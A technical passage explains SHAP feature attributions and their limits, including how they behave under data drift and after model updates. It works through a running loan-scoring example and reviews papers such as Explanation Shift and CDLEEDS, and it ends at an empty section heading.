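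Tree SHAP organises this work so that paths with a common beginning share their calculations. For a model of T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, the time grows in proportion to T·L·D². A thousand trees of depth six have at most 64 leaves each, so the calculation takes about 2.3 million basic steps, however many features the dataset contains. The result has no sampling error. The algorithm has to read the branches of each tree, so it cannot explain a neural network or a model that the lender can only query through a vendor's interface.

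The gain in speed can determine whether explaining a whole dataset is feasible. Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for their kidney disease data, with 10,745 patient visits and 333 features, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and more than three years for interaction values.

Interaction values split an explanation further, into a main effect for each feature and a joint effect for each pair. With (0,0) as background, version A has main effects of 0.5 and 0.1 and a joint effect of zero. Version B has main effects of 0.1 and 0.1 and a joint effect of 0.4. In version B, low debt therefore matters mostly in combination with a steady income, which the ordinary attributions of 0.3 and 0.3 do not show.

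### The original experiments

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared attributions from Kernel SHAP, an older sampling method and LIME with the true Shapley values for two decision trees. One tree used all ten of its features, and the other used only three of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP came close to the true values with fewer model queries than the older sampling method, while LIME's attributions could differ substantially from them.

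They also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the credit for simple outcomes. Thirty people divided credit for a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. Another 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men whose payment depended on their highest score. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. These results are evidence that the Shapley value matches common ideas of fair credit in small problems. The studies did not test whether an explanation helps people predict what a complicated model will do.

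In a last experiment, Lundberg and Lee used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For each method, they removed the 20% of pixels that would, according to that method, do most to turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, removing the pixels picked out by methods closer to the Shapley values changed the network's output more. SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples.

In broader tests in 2019, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods by 21 measures, on three kinds of model and three datasets, and Tree SHAP did best overall. In 12 further scenarios, methods based on Shapley values matched the explanations that people gave. The team designed the measures itself, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

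### When features depend on each other

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. This is the conditional value function. If S includes an applicant's steady income but not her debt, her debt should be drawn from the distribution among people with steady incomes. But to make the calculation manageable, they suggest drawing the absent features independently of those in S. This gives the marginal value function, which the most widely used software relies on.

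The two can give very different answers. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants were (1,1) and half were (0,0), so steady income and low debt always went together. With these applicants as background, the base value is 0.5 for both versions, and the attributions for the applicant (1,1) are as follows.

| Version and value function | Steady income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 0.25 | 0.05 |
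| A, conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B, marginal | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B, conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The conditional attributions are identical for A and B. The two versions give different outputs only for applicants with a steady income and high debt. The data contains no such applicants, so the conditional calculation never evaluates either version on them. The marginal calculation does, by combining one applicant's income with another's debt, so its attributions differ between A and B.

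Researchers disagree about whether that is an advantage. Jullum and colleagues object that marginal attributions depend on the model's output for implausible inputs, unlike any in its training data, and that this output has little practical relevance. They warn that the results can mislead when features are strongly related. LIME has the same weakness when it samples tabular data.

Conditional Shapley values can give high importance to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model where this happens to body mass index, because the index is correlated with features the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. This can help someone check whether a model relies indirectly on a protected characteristic such as sex, but it does not help a developer find the input that causes an error.

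Conditional values are also much harder to estimate. If one feature is a height of 5.879 feet, few people in the data will match it exactly, and fewer still will match on several features at once. Practical methods have to accept near matches, assume a form for the distribution, or train another model to fill in the missing values. Users usually can't check how accurate the result is, because they don't know the true conditional distribution. According to Jullum and colleagues, Tree SHAP's path-dependent variant, which estimates conditional values from the share of training examples that went down each branch, is often severely biased.

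Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning what function the model computes and conditional values for learning what information its predictions carry. Their advice implies that marginal values are better for detecting what an update did to a model, since an update can change the function where the current data are sparse. Marginal values are also more widely used in practice. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, attribute this partly to the causal argument that the marginal calculation describes what happens when someone sets a feature to a given value and leaves the rest alone.

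### What an attribution cannot reveal

A positive attribution does not always mean that raising the feature would raise the score, though people often read it that way. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example with the model g(x) = x1 − x2² and a person with x2 = 4, where a small increase in x2 lowers the score at a rate of 8. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background, its Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value for the same model and person is 28 − 16 = +12.

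Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is a general problem. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the base value. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature in a model without interactions gets the attribution it would get alone.

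Suppose a user wants to know whether a little more income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and decides by looking only at the attribution. Her decision rule has a worst-case probability of being right when the score rises, and another when it falls. The theorem states that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin already achieves.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model with one feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the background. Raising or lowering the model's output away from x changes this average, so the attribution can take any value while the model's behaviour near x stays the same. One model can therefore rise at x and another fall there, with the same attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. Two versions of a model could then have equal attributions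 for an applicant but respond in opposite ways to a small change in her income.

The theorem assumes that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP correctly recovers a feature's effect. It also does not rule out better results when the user knows something about the model beyond the attribution. The theorem is about what a user can infer from the attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

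Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages, since a worst case might be rare. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 examples per network. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at finding which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets. The networks were small and trained in the ordinary way, so the failure does not require a contrived model.

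They propose querying the model directly instead. To test whether an output changes by more than 1% when ten features change by 5%, about 20,000 queries are enough to avoid false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. A few queries may be enough for a question about one applicant and one feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions. It finds that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and proposes attributions to groups instead. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models whose scores only rank components against each other, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking. The method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply to it, but this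 does not show that its answers are reliable.

Other objections concern feature rankings. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. They don't establish how common such cases are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. When a lender retrains its model, the order of two correlated features can therefore change even if nothing has changed in the world. Averaging attributions over many models makes them more stable, but the average no longer describes the one model that made the decision.

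### Uncertainty and reporting

Users often average the absolute SHAP values of many inputs to rank features globally. Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for these averages, but the intervals concern the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not the function that a particular model computes. Inserting a fitted model's predictions into the SHAP formula gives a biased estimate, because the model's errors shrink too slowly as the data grow. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that correct for these errors, and they smooth the absolute value near zero because its sharp corner interferes with the calculation.

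For a lender, the method's target is unusual because retraining the model does not alone change it. The target can change only if the applicants or how they repay change. However, the method assumes that any mixture of two applicants' features could occur in a real applicant, which is false if steady income and low debt always go together.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and that authors should report the ones they make. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think much of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for stating which question an attribution answers.

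The essential entries in a record of a SHAP explanation are the model version, the background data, the value function and the estimation method. In the loan example, replacing the reference applicant (0,0) with (1,0) changes version B's attributions from 0.3 each to 0 for steady income and 0.5 for low debt. If the lender's files contain only the attributions, a later reader cannot tell whether the background or the model changed.

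## SHAP values over time when the model stays fixed

An attribution can change even if nobody has touched the model. Suppose the lender keeps version A but replaces the reference applicant (0,0) with a sample of recent applicants, half of whom have a steady income and none of whom have low debt. For a linear model and the marginal value function, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = a_i · (x_i − μ_i)

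where a_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i is its average in the background. For the applicant (1,1), steady income now gets 0.5 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and low debt gets 0.1 · (1 − 0) = 0.1.

| Background | Base value | Steady income | Low debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Half with steady income, none with low debt | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both explanations are correct. A steady income still adds 0.5 to anyone's score, but it now distinguishes this applicant from only half of the people in the background. Someone who compared only the attributions could easily conclude that the model now relies less on income.

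The lender can avoid this by freezing the background along with the model. The exact SHAP values for a given applicant then never change. Path-dependent Tree SHAP has this property automatically because it uses the counts of training examples stored in the tree. With both the model and background fixed, a change in the attributions across all applicants must come from the applicants themselves, so the lender could use attributions for monitoring.

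### Attributing the model's errors

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues looked for faults in a model by explaining its loss, the error it makes on each case, instead of its prediction. The calculation is the same, except that the squared error (y − f(x))² replaces f(x), where y is the true outcome. A negative attribution means the feature reduced the error, and a positive one means it increased the error.

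An applicant has a steady income and high debt, (1,0), and the background is (0,0). Version A predicts 0.7 for her and would predict 0.2 without the steady income. If she repays (y = 1), her steady income lowers the squared error from 0.64 to 0.09, so its loss attribution is −0.55. If she defaults (y = 0), it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.49, so its loss attribution is +0.45.

When 70% of such applicants repay, the average loss attribution of steady income is −0.25. If higher interest rates reduce that share to 30%, the average rises to +0.15, so the feature now increases the model's loss on average. The ordinary SHAP value of her steady income stays at 0.5.

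Lundberg and colleagues tested the idea on records of 147,000 hospital procedures from 2012 to 2016. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long a procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of data and treated the next three years as a simulated deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software error.

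The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, probably because most procedures took place in other rooms. But the loss attribution of the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began.

The same plots revealed two problems that the team had not introduced deliberately. The loss attribution for general anaesthesia spiked soon after deployment, and the team traced the spike to a temporary fault in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the model's error at first but gradually came to increase it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long a procedure for that condition took. These two discoveries are better evidence for the method than the swapped rooms, where the team already knew which plot to check. With thousands of features, a hospital would also need a rule for choosing which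 plots to examine.

All of this requires true outcomes, because y appears in the loss. A hospital learns how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a lender may wait years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines how such delays affect a simulated mental health classifier. Its alarm was set to sound when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, dropped by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With a delay of one week, it sounded several steps later, and with delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it never sounded during the simulation.

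### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a way to monitor attributions without outcomes. They compute SHAP values for held-out data from the training period and for new data, label the two sets "old" and "new", and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If this classifier cannot, the model is treating the new data much as it treated the old.

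They measure success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen new explanation as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The second classifier is linear, so its coefficients also indicate which features' attributions have shifted.

SHAP values can shift even when the distribution of predictions does not. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the model is f(x) = x1 + x2. In the old data, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. With the old data as background, x1 averages 0.5 and x2 averages 1.5, so their attributions are x1 − 0.5 and x2 − 1.5.

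| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 to 3, most often near 2 | 1 to 3, most often near 2 |
| Attribution of x1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of x2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The paper wrongly describes the predictions as uniform between 0 and 3, but it is right that their distribution stays the same. The attributions, however, no longer overlap. With a fixed background, the predictions cannot shift unless the attributions do too, because each prediction is the sum of its attributions and the base value.

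The result depends on keeping the old background. If the user recomputed the background from the new data, the averages would become 1.5 and 0.5, both attributions would again range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the explanations would no longer show the shift. A lender that refreshes its background every month could therefore miss the change it wants to detect.

A simple check of x1 would also have revealed this shift. The advantage of monitoring SHAP values over checking the inputs is that it avoids pointless alarms about features the model does not use. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on an outcome that did not depend on a third feature, x3, so the model did not use it. They then added 1 to x3 throughout the new data. A test on the inputs detected a change, but the SHAP values stayed the same.

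In another experiment, the outcome was the product x1·x2 plus a little noise, and the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately detected no change, but tests on their SHAP values showed a very clear one. When the features in the background data are uncorrelated and average zero, each feature's SHAP value for x1·x2 is exactly half the prediction, so monitoring the predictions would have detected the change too.

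The team also used US Census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They trained the model on 2014 data from California and compared its explanations for that data with its explanations for 2018 data. The explanations differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. These results show that the detector responds to differences between populations, but they do not show that the model had become less accurate.

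Mougan and colleagues say that their method cannot detect real drift or predict a loss of accuracy. Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), extends the work and treats performance as a separate problem. It studies deterioration using estimates of the model's uncertainty and a second model that explains those estimates.

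### Explaining a change in the average score

When its average score moves, a lender may want to know which change among the applicants moved it. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) answer this in *SHAPSHIFT* with Shapley values whose "players" are changes in the make-up of the population instead of features. Each player is a change in one proportion, such as the share of applicants with a steady income, or the share of those steady earners who have low debt.

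Suppose that last year 60% of the lender's applicants had a steady income, and half of each income group had low debt. Version A's average score was 0.55. This year only 40% have a steady income, but all of them have low debt, while half of the other applicants still do. The average score is now 0.47.

If only the share with steady incomes had changed, the average would have been 0.45. If only the share with low debt had changed, it would have been 0.58. Shapley values average each change's effect over the two possible orders of the changes, which attributes −0.105 to the fall in steady incomes and +0.025 to the fall in debt among people with steady incomes. Together they equal the total change of −0.08.

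For a single decision tree, the proportions at the branches always account for the whole change. For a forest, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree, add a term for whatever its branches leave unexplained, and choose the tree with the smallest term. For other models, they grow a surrogate tree designed to keep this term small. In a test with a neural network that predicts diabetes, their surrogate left 8.1% of the change unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary surrogate.

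Across 250 shifts between US states and years in Census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. But because a forest contains many trees, another tree with a slightly larger unexplained part might divide the change among quite different groups.

The method doesn't need data on outcomes. It explains a change in predictions, and that change may be appropriate. In the loan example, version A could be as accurate this year as last, with the lower average correctly reflecting that fewer applicants have a steady income.

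### Measuring how steady the explanations are

Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a score for how predictably an explanation changes over time. For each time window t, they summarise a feature's SHAP values by their median, F_t. They then forecast each median from the earlier ones:

F̂_t = (1 − λ)·F̂_{t−1} + λ·F_{t−1} + β·d_{t−1}

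d_t = (1 − μ)·d_{t−1} + μ·(F_t − F_{t−1})

Here F̂_t is the forecast and d_t is an estimate of the recent trend. The settings λ, β and μ, each between 0 and 1, control how strongly the forecast follows the latest value, how much it uses the trend, and how quickly the trend estimate adapts. In this formula, μ is a setting and not an average. The forecast error is scaled by the typical spread of the series:

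r_t = (F_t − F̂_t) / s

where s is the median distance of the values from their own median. The Temporal Consistency Index is

TCI = 1 − Σ ω_t · r_t² / (τ² + r_t²)

where the sum runs from the second window to the last. The weights ω_t add up to 1 and are equal by default, and τ sets how large an error has to be to matter. An index of 1 means that the medians followed the forecast exactly. An explanation that changes at a steady rate can still score well, because the forecast follows trends.

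Each term has an upper limit, so one window out of nine can lower the index by at most an eighth, however large the jump. Ostrowski and colleagues therefore also report the contribution of each window, which shows when a break occurred.

The index can also miss a change in the attributions. It is defined as 1 when s is zero, on the grounds that the series must then be constant, but s is zero whenever more than half the values are identical. Suppose the lender changes the background in the fourth month, so its monthly attributions for steady income are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The index would be a perfect 1 even though the attribution had halved.

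Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on three simulated time series that alternated between stable and unstable segments. The unstable segments had a sudden jump in the averages, a gradual drift, or more noise along with different relationships between the series. They trained a boosted tree model and a neural network to predict whether an observation came from a stable or an unstable segment. They trained each model once, on six segments that included all three kinds of instability, then applied it unchanged to nine later windows.

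Both models remained accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.93 in every window and often close to 1. For the boosted trees, the median SHAP value of the first series stayed fairly steady for stable observations. For unstable observations it rose and fell in a cycle, and the largest forecast errors tended to come every third window, when the noisier pattern returned.

This shows that explanations can vary a great deal while accuracy stays high. The variation does not mean the explanations were faulty. Attributions should differ between the three kinds of instability the model recognises, and the mixture of kinds changed from window to window. The index would give a low score even to correct explanations if the population changed. Because it uses only the attributions, it also cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model is failing.

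### Whether attributions warn of failure

Ordinary SHAP values depend on the applicants' features, the model and the background. Real drift alone changes none of these, so the SHAP value of steady income stayed at 0.5 in the example of higher interest rates.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) illustrates this limit with loan data. When the researchers changed only the labels for loan default, every measure based on inputs and predictions stayed exactly at its baseline. When they changed the features in two scenarios and also flipped 2% to 20% of the labels in one, the measures were identical in both. This follows by construction because the measures don't use labels, and the same is true of SHAP values when the model stays fixed.

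Failures can also go unnoticed when several monitors run together. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. These monitors included tests on the three features that SHAP ranked highest.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, studied drift in the inputs, which can in principle change SHAP values. They trained random forests and boosted trees on several datasets, added noise to the test data, and compared the features with the largest average absolute Tree SHAP values before and after. On synthetic data, a forest's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features and their order stayed the same. On crime data with stronger noise, AUC fell by a similar amount and the top three features changed almost completely.

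In a dataset of criminal defendants, strong drift raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for a protected group and from 10% to 36% for the comparison group. Age, one of the two features that Zafar and colleagues had altered, was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the drift, so an auditor who checked only those five would have missed the rise in false positives.

They attribute the stability to the way local methods fit a simple model to altered copies of one input, but that describes LIME, not Tree SHAP. A more likely reason is that a ranking of averages discards most of the information in the attributions. A classifier like the one Mougan and colleagues used, which compares whole distributions, might have detected shifts that left the ranking unchanged.

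Zafar and colleagues recommend combining SHAP with other monitors and calling for an audit when any of them raises an alert. Their system called for an audit in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model, including one where the AUC of a forest model for credit decisions had not changed. Every experiment included drift, so the results do not show how often the system would raise false alarms, a risk the team acknowledges.

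Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, asked whether explanations change early enough to be useful, a question they say earlier studies on tabular data had not addressed. They used neural networks that classify graphs, such as networks of transactions, and explained them with masks that score the importance of each connection instead of with SHAP. Both the classifier and the explainer stayed fixed. The classifier output a set of labels that should include the true one at least 90% of the time, and they recorded a failure when the rate fell below 90%.

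They expected SHAP values to give an early warning only if the model could use another feature when one became unreliable. For example, a lender's model might recognise a steady income from either payslips or regular bank deposits. If payslips gradually disappear, the attributions shift to deposits while the predictions stay correct. The predictions fail only when deposits become unreliable too, so the lender can see the shift before then.

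The experiments mostly supported this. In four kinds of gradual drift, the alarm came a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before failure. For one of the four, the original measure reacted 14 steps too late, and the researchers added a second measure afterwards to catch it. The alarm gave no warning when both parts of the graph that the model could use collapsed at once. Of 30 trained models, 12 had too weak a fallback, and for these the original measure typically reacted after the failure.

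The original measure also missed a change in the background density of the graphs. It raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs, although the guarantee failed in all of them. The added measure raised an alarm in 29 of these runs, but it also gave a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs held out for testing.

Szandala and Raczkowski first simulated gradual drift in real Bitcoin transaction data by removing highly connected transactions and then making illicit ones resemble legal ones. The original measure gave a warning a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, with no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The data also included the real, sudden shutdown of a darknet market. None of the label-free monitors gave a warning before or during the shutdown. The illicit transactions that followed looked different, and the classifier missed them but kept relying on the same kinds of connection.

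## Explanations that go out of date when the model is updated

When the lender replaces version A with version B, every explanation on file describes a model that no longer makes decisions. Some of those explanations are also correct for version B. With (0,0) as the background, an applicant with no steady income and low debt has SHAP values of 0 for income and 0.1 for debt under both versions. The applicant with a steady income and low debt also gets the same score from both versions, but her SHAP values change from 0.5 for income and 0.1 for debt to 0.3 for each. The lender would like to know which explanations have changed without recomputing all of them.

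An explanation of version A remains as accurate about version A after version B replaces it. If an applicant disputes a loan refusal from March, the lender needs the explanation of the model it used in March. That explanation is outdated only as a description of how the lender's current model scores her.

### Attributions while a model learns

Haug and colleagues also tracked SHAP values on the synthetic data in which virtual drift moved the decision boundary of a logistic regression. They plotted the average attributions for each of four successive batches of 250 observations. The second batch brought virtual drift, the third real drift and the fourth both, and the averages changed considerably each time.

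A logistic regression is linear until its last step, which converts the result into a probability. If the attributions explain the result before that step, an update that changes a feature's coefficient also changes that feature's attribution for everyone whose value differs from the background average. Plots of attributions averaged over a batch also depend on who is in the batch, so they mix changes in the model with changes in the data.

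The same difficulty affects their example from real data. *TüEyeQ, a rich IQ test performance data set* (Kasneci, Kasneci and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which covers 315 university students who each took a 56-item IQ test. The test has four blocks, each with a different type of puzzle. The model's task, as *Do your eye movements reveal your performance on an IQ test?* explains, is to predict whether a participant will solve a given item. Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these records as a stream and treated each switch to a new block as concept drift. They plotted the five features whose median SHAP values varied most, and all five values changed a great deal. For example, the task identifier counted more heavily against success in the later blocks, which they describe as harder.

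But the task identifier is different in the later blocks. If its numerical code rises through the test and its coefficient is negative, its SHAP value will fall from block to block even if the model never changes. The team's later experiment followed the same 100 observations through training, so it is better evidence that updates alone make explanations outdated.

An update can also make explanations go out of date without any drift. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that explains decisions with rules instead of attributions. To imitate retraining, the paper splits a census dataset in half, trains a small decision tree on each half, and explains the same person's prediction under both trees. Some of the rules and examples that describe how to change the first tree's decision do not fully hold for the second.

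### From a changed prediction to a changed explanation

Haug and colleagues derive their method from local accuracy, the condition that the base value and the attributions add up to the score. So when an update changes the model's score for an applicant, the base value or at least one of her attributions must also change.

This argument is correct for SHAP, but the whole change may be in the base value. If the lender added 0.05 to every score, the base value would rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and every attribution would stay the same.

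The argument does not hold for LIME. Haug and colleagues count LIME among the methods with this property, but Lundberg and Lee had already pointed out that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee it. Suppose an update to version A raises the scores of (1,1) and (0,0) by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1. If all four masks have equal weight, these changes cancel out in the regression. LIME returns the same coefficients, 0.5 and 0.1, and the same intercept, 0.2, even though the applicant's score has risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

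Haug and colleagues also state the converse, that a changed explanation implies a changed score. For SHAP, local accuracy supports this only for the total of the attributions, which changes exactly when the score minus the base value changes. The individual attributions can change while their total stays the same. The table gives the individual attributions and their total for the four kinds of applicant, with (0,0) as background and attributions in the order income, debt.

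| Applicant | Score minus base value, A | Score minus base value, B | Attributions, A | Attributions, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If the lender checked only the total, it would recompute the explanation for (1,0) but wrongly keep the one for (1,1), whose total stays at 0.6 while 0.2 moves from income to debt.

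The check fails because it uses only two masks, the one that keeps every feature and the one that keeps none. SHAP values also depend on all the masks in between. With ten features, there are 1,024 masks, and 1,022 of them don't affect the total.

The loan example doesn't depend on an unlikely coincidence either. Version B reflects a fall in repayment among people with steady incomes and high debts. Repayment in the applicant's own group did not change, so a well-fitted model should give her the same score. The update changed the scores of the people SHAP compares her with.

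The result also depends on the background. If the reference applicant were (1,0) instead, the update would lower the base value from 0.7 to 0.3 and raise the total for (1,1) from 0.1 to 0.5, so the check would detect the change. A lender could also save some of the masks it used for each explanation and query the new version on a few of them. In the loan example, the mask that keeps only income would reveal the update, because its output falls from 0.7 to 0.3. With many features, this spot check could still miss a change that affects only a few masks.

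*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows how often decisions can stay the same while attributions change. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained its predictions for 120 people. He then kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age range, trying three, five and ten ranges and two ways of drawing them. To rule out sampling noise, he repeated explanations with nothing changed, and counted a change as large only if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those repeats.

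The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, depending on the ranges, the SHAP value of age changed by a large amount while the class stayed the same. A lender that monitored only its decisions would therefore miss most of these changes. Checking the exact score might catch some of them, since a score can change without crossing the threshold, but Patel's figures do not show how many. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same for a typical person. Patel's experiment also changes the input as much as the model. He proves that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding ages inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original forest with the ages of both the person and the background data already rounded.

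Some researchers regard changing explanations as a fault in the explainer. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and those obtained after small changes. In one variant, the changes are successive updates to the model. For the applicant (1,1), the Euclidean distance between (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) is 0.28, so the index would be 0.78 instead of a perfect 1, even though both explanations are correct.

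Sengupta and colleagues intend the index for updates that barely change the model's predictions, and version B changes one score by 0.4. But to know whether an update is that small, the lender has to compare the two versions' predictions for many applicants. Neither equal accuracy nor an equal score for the applicant in question is enough to show it.

### What recomputation costs

The safest policy is to recompute every explanation after every update. Suppose the lender has 10,000 explanations on file and uses Kernel SHAP with 1,000 masks and a background of 100 past applicants. For each mask, Kernel SHAP evaluates the model once per background applicant, so one explanation takes 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 model evaluations, and recomputing all 10,000 takes one billion.

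These settings are modest. The default number of masks in the SHAP documentation is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, so a model with 20 features would need more than two billion evaluations. For larger problems, the documentation suggests summarising the background or using a single reference input. Using a single reference applicant would reduce the number of evaluations a hundredfold, but the attributions would then explain how each prediction differs from that applicant's prediction, instead of from the average prediction across the background.

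Patel reports that one explanation of his random forest took about 2.5 seconds with 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, or 60,000 evaluations. At that rate, a billion evaluations would take between 11 and 12 hours. That is easily fast enough for a lender that retrains once a month, especially if it divides the work among several machines, but too slow for one whose model learns from every new repayment.

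As with LIME, the lender can reuse the old inputs but not version A's scores for them. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) makes the same distinction about a proposed permanent store of observations about a model. After the model is retrained, the stored predictions and explanations may no longer hold, but the inputs still show which regions are worth querying again.

Recomputing explanations takes much less computation for linear models and decision trees, which do not need Kernel SHAP, and the linearity of SHAP values reduces it further for some updates. The lender can also wait to recompute an explanation until someone asks for it. But if it needs current explanations for all its customers and can only query the model, it has to decide which explanations to recompute first.

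### How CDLEEDS looks for outdated explanations

Haug and colleagues designed CDLEEDS (Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams) to make that choice without computing any attributions. They start from the check on the total. After each update, the lender could query the new version once per stored applicant, subtract the base value and compare the result with the old version's. For 10,000 applicants, this takes 10,000 evaluations, plus those for the base value, instead of a billion.

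They consider even this to take too many resources when there are many customers and the model changes constantly, and they expect comparisons between single points in time to be noisy. CDLEEDS avoids querying old applicants again by using the scores of new applicants who resemble them. It groups recent observations in a tree, where each leaf (a group at the end of a branch) holds similar observations.

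1. The model scores a new observation, and CDLEEDS subtracts a baseline. The baseline is the model's score for a running average of past observations, in which each new one has a weight of 0.001.
2. CDLEEDS passes the observation down the tree, at each branch choosing the side whose centre is more similar. The leaf it reaches stores the observation and its score minus the baseline, and drops its oldest entry once it holds 200.
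3. If any observation in the leaf is too different from the leaf's centre, the leaf splits. The two least similar observations become the centres of two new leaves, and the others join the nearer one. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.95.
4. If the leaf does not split, a t-test compares the average of its older half with the average of its newer half. If they differ at the 1% significance level, CDLEEDS raises an alert for that leaf.
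5. If one side of a branch has received nothing for 100 observations while the other side has, CDLEEDS removes the split and merges the two sides.

CDLEEDS checks whether a stored explanation needs recomputing by finding the leaf most similar to the applicant. It runs SHAP again if that leaf has raised an alert or if the applicant now belongs to a different leaf.

The observations in a leaf resemble each other and arrived recently, so Haug and colleagues call them a spatiotemporal neighbourhood. A wide neighbourhood hides local changes, while a narrow one contains few observations and makes the tree large. The method also takes time to react, because in a full leaf 100 new applicants must arrive before the newer half contains only scores from the new version.

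CDLEEDS tests the total, so it can miss a redistribution between features. In the loan example, its similarity measure would put (1,1) and (1,0) in separate leaves, and the scores in the first leaf would stay at 0.8. An alert would then depend on the baseline. If the running average is close to (0,0), the baseline hardly changes and the leaf raises no alert. If the running average is (0.5, 0.5), the baseline falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the leaf may raise an alert. That alert would be correct, but it would rely on an input that matches no real applicant, because an applicant either has a steady income or doesn't.

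### How many recalculations it saved

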